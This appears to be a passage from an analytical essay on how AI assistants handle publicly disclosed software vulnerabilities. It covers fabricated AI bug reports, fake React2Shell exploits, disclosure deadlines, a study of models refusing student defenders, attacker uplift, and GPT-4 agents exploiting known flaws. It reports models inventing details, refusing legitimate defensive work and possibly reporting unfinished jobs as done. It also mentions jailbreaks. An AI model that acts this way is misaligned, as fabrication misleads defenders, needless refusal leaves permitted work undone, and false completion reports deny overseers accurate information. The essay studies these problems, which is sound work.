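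Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, about the level before AI-written reports became common, while the number of reports had roughly doubled from the 2025 rate. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, even though every report curl had received in recent months involved AI in some way. Better models probably explain much of this, but curl had also stopped paying rewards, which removed a reason to send in junk, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. The project's current policy still offers no money.

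Some reports still contain invented details, but more subtly. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by a maintainer of other open source software, describes reports that assume an attacker has already broken in by some other route, then present the normal consequences as a new flaw. The maintainer sees this most often when someone tells a model to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious ones. The model then invents the conditions that would make its finding true, much as a model asked for a workaround tends to produce one.

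### React2Shell and the tests that didn't work

The curl maintainers could read their own code and see that a report was wrong. Most administrators can't do that with the software they run, so they look for a test, but many of the tests circulating in December 2025 were worthless.

React is a popular toolkit for building websites, and Next.js is a framework built on it. On 3 December 2025 their developers disclosed CVE-2025-55182, soon known as React2Shell, and released fixes the same day. The flaw let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in, and it had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered it, at first withheld the technical details to give people time to patch.

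Others filled the gap within hours with supposed proofs of concept. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that many were not genuine. These fakes worked only if a site's developers had already done something dangerous themselves, which the real flaw did not require. An administrator who tried one on an ordinary vulnerable site would see it fail and could conclude that the site was safe. Publications and even some vulnerability databases had passed the fakes on. Davidson also worried that they would leave people unprepared for a real proof of concept, which began circulating about 30 hours after the disclosure.

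Language models seem to have written most of the early fakes. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploits, had approved 128 exploits for React2Shell and blocked 127. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) describes the first wave as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. VulnCheck sells sorted exploit data, so it has some interest in unsorted data looking bad, and Baines doesn't explain how the reviewers identified AI-generated code. Still, the account fits Davidson's. Neither counted how many defenders trusted a fake test, so React2Shell shows how false reassurance can spread but not how much harm it did.

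Other tests were wrong for reasons unrelated to invented details. Some scanners flagged sites that their hosting companies were already protecting. Many tools that list a program's components failed to flag Next.js as vulnerable, because it includes its own copy of React. The developers had published a second identifier, CVE-2025-66478, so that Next.js users would notice, but the catalogue later marked it as a duplicate. Davidson advised anyone still unsure to patch.

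Detection engineers had a similar problem months earlier. They study published exploits and write rules that recognise the exploits' traffic on a network. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) point out that a rule based on an invented exploit looks for traffic that real attackers don't send, so it misses their attacks. Both work at GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet. h0wdy came across two suspect exploits for Cisco products in two days, and could have spent a whole day on the first if researchers at VulnCheck hadn't helped identify it as a fake.

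Meanwhile, real attacks had begun within hours of the React2Shell disclosure. By mid-December, CyberScoop's *React2Shell vulnerability fallout spreads* put the number of affected organisations at more than 60, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Microsoft had found several hundred compromised machines. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a report by Japan's national response team, describes a case in which several attackers got into the same victim's systems within a short time. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reports that attackers created new user accounts and installed remote-control software so they could come back, and hid their activity from monitoring tools. If an administrator believed a false test for a week before patching, the patch would not have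 removed any attacker who had got in by then.

Reacting too fast can also cause harm. The network company Cloudflare suffered significant failures on 5 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025) traces them to a change the company was making to detect and block React2Shell attacks. Cloudflare's engineers had accurate information about the flaw and still caused an outage with a hurried stopgap. An administrator who applies a stopgap that a model made up runs the same risk and gets no protection.

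### How many people have to check?

An assistant could avoid the danger of invented details by giving no details and replying only "check the vendor's advisory". That would protect more people only if enough of them checked the advisory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 administrators who run Larkfile 4.2 ask a model whether a flaw affects them. Answering from memory, the model correctly tells 600 of them that version 4.3 fixed it. It tells 250 that 4.1 fixed it, so they believe they are safe. It gives the remaining 150 a version later than the true one, such as 4.4, so they still know they need to update. If the other 750 patch, the 250 servers whose administrators believe they are safe stay exposed.

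Now suppose the model's only answer is "check the advisory". Everyone who checks learns that 4.2 is vulnerable and patches it. If a share $c$ of them check, $1000 \times (1 - c)$ servers remain exposed, which is fewer than 250 only if $c$ is above 75%.

The assumption that everyone patches once they know is too generous, but it doesn't affect the comparison. If only half of those who know patch their servers, the answer from memory leaves 625 servers exposed, and so does the bare pointer when 75% of users check. The threshold does depend on the model's accuracy. A model that wrongly reassured only 50 people in 1,000 would do better than the pointer unless more than 95% of users checked.

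React2Shell gives some idea of how hard it is to reach 75%. Nine days after the disclosure, despite worldwide news coverage, more than half of the systems at risk were still unpatched, according to ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025). The comparison is loose, because some owners will have read the advisory and put off the update. But a one-line referral from a chatbot is a much weaker prompt to act than worldwide news coverage.

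The assistant could instead pass on the alarming answers, with their uncertainty stated, and hold back the reassuring ones. It can tell which is which by comparing the user's version with the fixed version it remembers. The 750 people for whom it recalls 4.3 or later would hear that they are probably vulnerable and should update. The other 250 would hear that Larkfile has a flaw that lets attackers in without a login, that the assistant isn't sure which version fixed it, and that the vendor's advisory lists the affected versions.

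| Share who check when told to | Exposed after a confident answer from memory | Exposed after "check the advisory" alone | Exposed after the combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| 60% | 250 | 400 | 100 |
| 40% | 250 | 600 | 150 |
| 20% | 250 | 800 | 200 |

The combined answer leaves fewer servers exposed than the confident one if anyone checks. It also does better than the bare pointer in every row, because most people get a usable warning without looking anything up. More people may also check, since "attackers can get in without a login" gives them a reason to open the advisory.

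The table doesn't count people among the 750 who would act on a confident answer but might do nothing if they heard "probably vulnerable". With 60% checking, the combined answer comes out 150 servers ahead of the confident one, so it would do worse if the hedging deterred more than a fifth of those 750 people. This is a reason to specify which detail is uncertain. "I'm not certain that 4.3 is the exact version, but 4.2 looks vulnerable" leaves the instruction to update intact, while a general warning that AI can make mistakes weakens every part of the answer equally.

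### Do wrong details also stop attackers?

Someone might reply that if the assistant gives everyone invented details, attackers will fail as well as defenders, so the harm will roughly cancel out.

The second exploit that h0wdy came across had turned up in recorded network traffic, so somebody had apparently tried to use it. The researchers who had analysed the real flaw confirmed that the exploit couldn't work. Amazon's security team saw the same thing on a larger scale with React2Shell, when many attackers tried public exploits that fail against real systems.

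An attacker finds out at once that an attempt has failed and can try something else. Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* (2025) describes an attacker whom Amazon watched send 116 requests in 52 minutes while troubleshooting. If each request had only a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of the 116 would succeed about 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a completely wrong approach will fail however often it is repeated. Even then, the attacker can drop it and wait for a genuine exploit, which took about 30 hours to appear in this case.

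A defender who has been wrongly told that version 4.1 fixed a flaw gets no sign of the mistake, because the server works normally until somebody breaks in. The false belief can outlast the fake exploits by months. Failed attacks may even make the defender's job harder, since Amazon noted that they fill a system's logs with noise, which can hide a more skilled attacker.

An attacker also needs less accuracy from an answer than an administrator does. The attacker can try the same method on thousands of servers and needs only a few to be vulnerable. The administrator is asking about one server, so being right about other servers doesn't make up for a wrong answer about that one.

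## How disclosure norms and defenders' needs bear on the answer

An assistant that refuses to discuss a flaw can't get its details wrong, so the harm from invented details might seem like a reason for silence. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to keep quiet about flaws, but they wrote their disclosure rules for people who know about a flaw that is still secret. Those rules offer much less guidance on repeating what others have already published.

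### Deadlines and delayed details

Finders who follow coordinated disclosure set different deadlines for going public. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an earlier date if attackers are already using the flaw, and a later one if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Before publishing, CERT/CC generally shares details only with trusted people who can help with the solution, and sometimes with operators of critical infrastructure that it believes is at risk.

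Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gave vendors longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until last month, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch came out, so that users had time to install it. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details anyway, unless the vendor was within two weeks of finishing one.

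The extra 30 days depend on the difference between announcing that a flaw exists and explaining how it works. In July 2025, Project Zero applied the same distinction to the start of the disclosure process. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team would still withhold the technical details and any proof of concept until the deadline, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

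Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open source software for flaws, reveals even less at first. For each finding it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the report. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the report, but once the report is public, anyone can check that Anthropic hasn't altered it. The company's disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 of these entries in early November 2026, most still without a product name.

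### Full disclosure and the case for restraint

Supporters of full disclosure want finders to publish everything immediately, without waiting for the vendor. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and that vendors delay repairs when there is no public scrutiny. CERT/CC accepts part of this argument. In its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

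The case for restraint is that before a patch exists, most users can do little with the details except switch the product off, while attackers can start working on exploits immediately. CERT/CC also thinks announcing flaws needlessly when there is no sign of exploitation may not be good for public safety. It thinks a disclosure deadline shorter than 45 days wouldn't realistically help large organisations.

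Finders also disagree about when a flaw stops being secret. The security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any published patch as public disclosure. One practical reason is that a skilled reader can compare the old code with the new and see what the vendor changed. Project Zero adopted its 30-day wait on the assumption that this comparison took attackers long enough for the wait to protect users.

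### How AI shortened the deadlines

Silvanovich (2026) says that assumption no longer holds in *Policy and Disclosure*, which announced Project Zero's new policy on 13 November. Attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the team treats the delay as zero, and withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Several people are also more likely to find the same flaw independently. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

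Under its new, simpler policy, Project Zero publishes the details a fixed number of days after reporting a vulnerability to the vendor, whether or not there is a patch. The wait is 90 days now and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The table shows when the details would come out if a vendor patched on day 47 or on day 83.

| Policy | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
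| 90+30 (until November 2026) | Day 77, 30 days after the patch | Day 113, 30 days after the patch |
| Full 90 (now) | Day 90, 43 days after the patch | Day 90, 7 days after the patch |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60, 13 days after the patch | Day 60, 23 days before the patch |
| Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30, 17 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

For now, a vendor that patches quickly gets a longer quiet period than before. The later steps are much stricter and depend on vendors speeding up. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports for 2026 by early November, with a median time to a fix of 42 days. Vendors closed 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. At that pace, Full 30 would make the details of two thirds of these flaws public before there was a fix. The true share is probably a little higher, because the 57 leave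 out reports that are still open, including six that have passed their deadline.

Vendors told Project Zero that cutting its deadline immediately could lead some of them to stop trying to meet it, or to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. The policy therefore shortens the deadline in steps.

Anthropic changed its policy three days later. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 it will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90. It still sees some value in delaying the details, and will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing them in full, down from 45.

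Finders set deadlines like these for themselves and sometimes miss them. Some weeks after the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the old 90-day limit without being disclosed. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had overdue reports on serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs people who trust one another, no matter how fast AI finds flaws and writes exploits.

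A recent case supports both sides. In August, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers and several companies worked quietly for two months to prepare fixes and other protections. During that time another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Such rediscovery makes long embargoes risky. The plan was to release the patches and the news together on 21 October. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the process nearly worked but broke down at the last moment. OpenAI has since developed a five-stage plan based on the experience. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, notes that the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

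### What someone who repeats a disclosure owes

Suppose a teacher describes the Larkfile flaw to a class, a journalist writes about it, and an assistant answers a question about it. None of them found the flaw or negotiated a date with the vendor. The norms of "responsible disclosure" contain at least three separate duties, rather than a general attitude of caution, and those duties apply to these three very differently.

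The duty to keep an embargo comes from receiving information in confidence. A journalist who receives the Larkfile advisory a week early, on condition of silence, has that duty, unlike one who reads it on the vendor's website. A language model learns mostly from text already online, so an assistant working from memory will rarely have an embargo to break.

Even finders who promised to keep a flaw's details private are no longer bound by that promise once the details are public. Project Zero may publish a flaw's details if others already have, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows the company to shorten its 30-day wait for the same reason. It would be strange to hold an assistant to a stricter rule than the finder.

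There are exceptions. A user may paste in a confidential draft advisory and ask for help with the wording, and the assistant shouldn't share its contents with anyone else. The training data may also include a leak from before the official announcement. If the model has no web search, a flaw that leaked just before its training cutoff has probably been officially announced by the time anyone asks about it, because developers typically release a model months after the cutoff and most of the embargoes described above last 30 to 90 days.

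An assistant with web search could find a leak within the hour, which would put it in much the same position as a journalist. It could still help without repeating how the flaw works. Before the PHP patches came out, many sites went offline as a precaution, and their owners needed to know only that something serious was coming.

The duty not to reveal more than has been published matters more for half-remembered flaws. Finders often release information in stages, and someone who supplies the next stage early is no longer repeating a disclosure. If Larkfile's vendor has published only the advisory, a teacher who explains it is passing on public information, but one who works out from the patch how to get past the login and shows the class has made a new disclosure.

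An assistant can reveal withheld details by accident, since models tend to fill gaps. Bard's account of the curl flaw gave nothing away only because it was wrong. A correct guess would have revealed what the curl project was holding back. Guessing at an unpublished detail therefore either misleads people or undoes the finder's delay in publishing it. An assistant that doesn't guess avoids both problems without having to work out whether its guess would be right.

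This gives no reason to withhold details that the assistant does remember from published text. It also gives no reason to withhold details that protect people, because finders who delay the technical explanation still want everyone to hear about the fix. The curl project announced its fixed version in advance for this reason.

The assistant can't tell how much has been published about a vulnerability since its training cutoff. There may have been only an advisory then, while a technical analysis and several public exploits may exist now. If so, refusing to explain the flaw because "details are not yet public" would be unhelpful, and the reason given would be false. The assistant can instead date its knowledge by saying, "As of my training cutoff, the vendor had published an advisory but no technical analysis."

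The remaining duty is to be accurate, and it applies to everyone who repeats a disclosure, however old and well known the flaw is. Finders take this duty seriously. CERT/CC includes vendors' statements in its notes even when they contradict its own assessment, and Anthropic generally has a person confirm each finding before it sends a report. A journalist can phone the vendor and a teacher can look up the advisory, but an assistant without web search can't check its memory. The best it can do is tell the user which details it remembers well, which it doesn't, and where to find the rest.

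The first duty is mostly about secrets an assistant doesn't have, so the answer depends almost entirely on the other two. Neither requires an assistant to refuse to discuss a public flaw.

### Who gains from published details

An assistant might have reason to keep quiet about flaws if discussing them helps attackers more than defenders. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model of when disclosure helps security, which weighs its benefit to attackers against its benefit to defenders. The balance differs from one detail to another. Knowing that "Version 4.3 fixes it" helps a Larkfile administrator a great deal and an attacker very little. Working exploit code mostly helps attackers, though professional testers also have uses for it.

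*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on flaws released through full disclosure with attacks on flaws released through more limited channels, and finds that attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster. An earlier version, *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012), also reports a higher risk of a first attack after full disclosure.

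This is evidence for restraint by finders, but nobody assigned flaws to the two groups at random. If finders tend to publish openly when a flaw is easy to exploit or when the vendor has ignored them, attackers might have targeted those flaws sooner anyway.

Full disclosure could still be worth it if it made vendors patch faster. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) examined how disclosure and patches affect attackers and vendors. Arora's group later concluded that disclosure does speed up patches, but the evidence is not that clear. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the group's figures for flaws from 2001 to 2003 as survival curves, which show the share of flaws still unpatched after a given number of days. The plain curves don't support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster.

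The two readings don't necessarily conflict. A plain curve compares all the public cases with all the private ones, and the groups may differ in severity or in the kind of vendor involved. In a private case, the vendor may also have been working on the fix before anyone else heard about the vulnerability. A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences, but the result then depends on which ones the researchers chose to include. The data are also more than twenty years old, from a time when few vendors had a security team.

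The findings on exploit code are more one-sided. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that when exploit code came out before the patch, attackers got a head start and companies showed no extra urgency to fix the flaw. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to patch first, so it has an interest in the topic, though not obviously in this result.

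Anthropic cites a long-held view among security professionals that ordinary reports of flaws help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers. This view rests on experience rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the studies above, where the clearest harm comes from exploits and from publishing before a fix exists.

These studies all measure the effects of publishing a detail for the first time. An assistant that repeats a six-month-old advisory doesn't change when attackers could first have read it, so we can't assume that repetition causes the faster spread that Mitra and Ransbotham found. Repetition might still help attackers in other ways, such as by making scattered information easier to use. The difference between kinds of detail still applies to an assistant. The studies give no reason to withhold the product's name, the severity or the fixed version,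 but some reason to be careful with working exploits.

### How long users stay exposed

Defenders need help most between the release of a patch and its installation, a period Silvanovich calls the patch gap. This gap is hard to measure because vendors know when they release a fix, but usually nobody knows when each user installs it. Project Zero's page has a column for the date the first known user device received protection, and the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

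React2Shell was patched slowly despite its publicity, which suggests that the delays are long. Users of open source software often have to wait for a patch to be released. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise, but after the original project is patched, the fix still has to reach everyone who uses a copy of the code.

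During this period, administrators need to know whether the flaw affects them, how urgent it is, and what they can do until they can update. If an assistant refuses to answer, they stay exposed until they find the answer elsewhere.

### How often assistants refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of such refusals. It uses prompts that students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the prompts while under attack, so every prompt was a real request from somebody with permission to defend the system. The dataset contains 2,390 exchanges with three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

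The models refused 12.2% of the time. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (making its settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues sorted prompts by keyword, and "CVE" was one of the keywords for the "assessing vulnerabilities" group, so questions about public flaws fall mostly in that group.

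Whether models refused a request depended heavily on its wording. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases like "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of prompts without them. They refused half of the prompts that had both an attack word and a claim of authorisation.

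These comparisons involve different prompts, and students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when their requests looked dangerous. Campbell and colleagues therefore had the claim of authorisation removed from refused prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself increases refusals, but if only the refused prompts were retried, some of the fall could be due to chance, because a model that refuses a question once may answer it the next time.

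The way the study counts refusals is a bigger problem. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a helpful explanation of a suspicious file. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%.

Those two percentages, along with the 80% agreement between the program and the readers, make it possible to estimate how far off the main results are. The program flagged half of this sample but only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the sample probably contained about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. If so, 35 of the 100 flagged responses weren't really refusals, and the program missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Applying those error rates to the whole dataset gives

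$$0.122 \times 0.65 + 0.878 \times 0.05 \approx 0.123$$

The overall rate hardly changes, because the missed refusals offset the false ones. The highest rates fall, including the one for system hardening, which drops from 43.8% to about 31%. These estimates assume that the program makes mistakes equally often on every task. That is doubtful, since answers about malicious software are the most likely to contain the suspect phrases. Campbell and colleagues treat their own figures as upper bounds.

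The three models are also about two years old, so the study can't show how often an assistant refuses defenders in December 2026. But Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Claude Fable 5 still block some harmless security requests because it deliberately set them to be cautious, though it doesn't give a rate.

Suppose an assistant refuses to answer 12% of the 1,000 fictional administrators who run Larkfile 4.2, and 60% of people look up the advisory when an assistant doesn't settle their question. Of the 120 administrators it refuses, 48 never look further, so their servers stay exposed. If the assistant had given those 120 the combined answer from the previous section, with a warning and a pointer to the advisory, only about 12 would have stayed exposed. The real difference could be larger, because people may take a refusal as a sign that the question was improper and not ask it elsewhere.

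Refusals are an even bigger problem for automated agents. After a refusal, a person can rephrase the question or open a browser. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent a company uses to respond to break-ins may fail at that step, and could report the job as finished while the system is still open to attack.

### Can't defenders just read the advisory?

The vendor's advisory is public, free and more reliable than a model's memory, so for some questions it matters little whether an assistant will discuss the vulnerability. An administrator who needs the exact range of affected versions should get it from the advisory, and an assistant that only half remembers the range should send them there.

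But sometimes there isn't an advisory. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish one, and reports that some have released a fix without one. Users of those projects may find only a line in the changelog. An assistant might not know about such a fix either, but telling people to read an advisory that doesn't exist won't help them.

An advisory helps only people who know to look for it, and with tens of thousands of new flaws a year, no administrator reads every notice. Many people start from a headline, a half-heard product name or an alarming email from a customer, and an assistant can use that to identify the flaw and the vendor responsible.

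Advisories can also be hard to follow. One entry on Anthropic's dashboard, for a flaw in the network analysis program Wireshark, is titled "TLS ECH transcript reconstruction heap overflow". A programmer who works on Wireshark knows what that means, but someone who looks after the computers at a dental practice probably doesn't, and needs to know what kind of problem it is, how serious it might be and whether it can wait until Monday. A model can reliably explain a type of flaw in plain language even if it has forgotten the version number, because it draws on thousands of documents about similar flaws.

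So the objection is a good reason not to guess details that only the advisory can confirm, but not a good reason to refuse to discuss the vulnerability. Someone who knows which product is affected, roughly what the flaw does and why it matters can find and use the advisory much more easily.

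## Whether repeating public information can help attackers

An attacker can read the same plain-language explanation that helps the person who looks after a dental practice's computers. The usual reply is that the information is already public, so an assistant does no harm by repeating it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The facts about the flaw are public.
2. Anyone who would misuse them can find them easily.
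3. The assistant only repeats them.
4. Therefore the answer gives an attacker no meaningful uplift. Uplift is what an answer adds to what the attacker could already do with other available tools and sources.

An assistant is only repeating public information, or close to it, when someone asks what the Larkfile flaw is. If someone asks for an exploit, though, there may be no published one, and the assistant would have to build it.

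### How much is public

A flaw can be public while the means of exploiting it are not. According to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, 19% of the 21,667 vulnerability disclosures the company collected in the first half of 2026 had public or functional exploit code. For the other four in five, "it's already public" applies only to the advisory, as far as Flashpoint knows. The share with exploit code will rise as the flaws age, and Flashpoint may have missed some code.

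Some public exploit code doesn't work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025, and it links much of the growth over the previous year to AI-generated code, some of which is broken. So a user who says that an exploit is already on GitHub may have seen one that doesn't work.

VulnCheck also found that roughly a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The criminals behind those attacks evidently didn't need a published exploit, but other attackers might have. An assistant that wrote an exploit for one of these flaws would have given them something that only a few groups had.

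### Could attackers find it anyway?

A skilled attacker can find an advisory or a technical analysis in minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker targeting Larkfile servers needs one hour to find and understand the published analysis and nine hours to build a working exploit. An assistant that explains the analysis perfectly would save at most one of those ten hours, while an assistant that builds the exploit could save nine.

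Beginners gain more from an explanation. They may not know which of the eight documents about Larkfile to trust, or may not understand any of them. An assistant that gathers the scattered facts, puts them in plain words and answers follow-up questions gives them help that a list of search results doesn't. But the beginner still has nine hours of harder work left. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a similar point about biological weapons, where access to information may not be the main obstacle.

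If attackers gain nothing from an assistant because public facts are easy to find, defenders should gain nothing either, and there would be little reason to answer anyone.

An attacker chooses a flaw and looks for everything about it, while an administrator often doesn't know there is anything to look for. An assistant that repeats public information is most useful to people who wouldn't otherwise have searched, and more of them are probably defenders than attackers. But some attackers are casual and give up when something takes effort, so the argument that attackers could find the information anyway applies better to determined attackers than to opportunists.

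### Recalling, looking up and working out

Whether an assistant only repeats public information depends on where its answer comes from. It can recall a fact it learned from published text, or look the fact up while answering. It can also work out a specific detail that it has neither retained nor looked up, either by reasoning from other facts or by trying possibilities until one succeeds.

An assistant that recalls or looks up a detail about a vulnerability is repeating what somebody has published, but one that works the detail out is adding something new, even if it uses only public information. A rough test is whether the detail already appears on a published page.

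Most inferences an assistant draws about a disclosed vulnerability are harmless. For example, it might compare the user's version 4.2 with the fixed version 4.3 and conclude that the server needs an update, or explain what a login bypass could mean for a dental practice. The risk comes from working out details that mainly help an attacker, such as the missing part of an exploit.

Suppose a user says they remember most of a Larkfile exploit and asks the assistant to fill in the rest. If the model has no memory of the missing part, anything it supplies is new, even though the request sounds like one for recall. The new part may not work, but if it does, the assistant has helped write an exploit that may not have been public before.

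A request to complete an exploit can be more sensitive when the model knows less about the flaw. With a famous old flaw, the model might only repeat text from thousands of web pages.

Completing a partly remembered exploit requires the same new work from an assistant whether the user is a student who half remembers a conference talk or an attacker who is pretending to. The assistant can't reliably tell which exploit details it recalled and which it worked out, because the same process generates both. But it can usually recognise when someone is asking it to complete an exploit.

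### Uplift has a moving baseline

A claim that an answer gives attackers no uplift needs a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk from open models, whose weights anyone can download, compared with what people could already do with closed models or a web search. For instance, a model that gives out biological information from Wikipedia merely duplicates an existing risk.

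Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework in which an analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. When they checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, they found six of the studies incomplete. People who disagreed about the danger had often analysed different steps.

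They also applied the framework to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, and in February 2024 judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They said this assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Models have improved enormously since then, so that judgement is more out of date than the framework.

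Anthropic illustrates how the baseline moves in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the uplift is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

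The Log4Shell example is about finding a flaw, but the same reasoning applies to explaining one. An explanation given on the morning of a disclosure may be more detailed than anything yet published, but a month later it may only repeat what is already on a dozen blogs. An answer provides zero uplift if it makes an attack no easier, even if someone still attacks the flaw.

This way of measuring has a problem because the baseline includes other AI models. If each developer compares its assistant with its competitors' assistants, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing, even though together they have made attacks much easier. It helps that Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, including hypothetical ones. The choice of baseline hardly matters when an assistant repeats an advisory, since the contents would be public even if language models didn't exist. It matters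 a lot for building exploits, because other models may be the only reason the task has become easy.

### What a description is worth to an attacker

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested fairly directly how much a public description of a flaw helps an AI system exploit it. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they gave GPT-4 tools including a browser, a terminal and web search, and five tries at exploiting each of 15 real flaws in a sealed test environment. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it had the CVE descriptions, but only one when it didn't.

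Memory can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws (82%) that became public after its training cutoff. The description specified what to look for, and GPT-4 carried out the remaining steps. Without the description, it still identified the correct flaw a third of the time, but it exploited only one of the flaws it had identified.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that repeating a description does harm. Fang and colleagues gave the same descriptions to nine other models, and none of them exploited any of the vulnerabilities. Since the text was identical, the difference came from the models' ability to act on it. An assistant that recited the description would have been of little help to someone who lacked that ability in 2024, and anyone who had it could have copied the description from the CVE List.

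Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures contain no instructions for exploiting the flaw, so an attacker has to recreate the steps. But their system could search the web and may have found some of the steps there, so the experiment doesn't show how much it worked out itself. The sample is also small enough that each flaw changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. *CVE-Bench* (2025) found a much narrower gap on a different set of flaws in web applications. The best systems exploited up to 25% of those flaws when given a description and 13% without one.

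Models have since become much better at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this combined measure, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Earlier models could rarely turn a known flaw into the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, but Mythos Preview often could, even with minimal information about the flaw.

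Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws. The organisations using it reported a surge of discoveries, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The newest evidence suggests that models are more capable even without a known flaw to work from. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have now solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network for testing hacking skills, even though the institute had planted no flaw in it.

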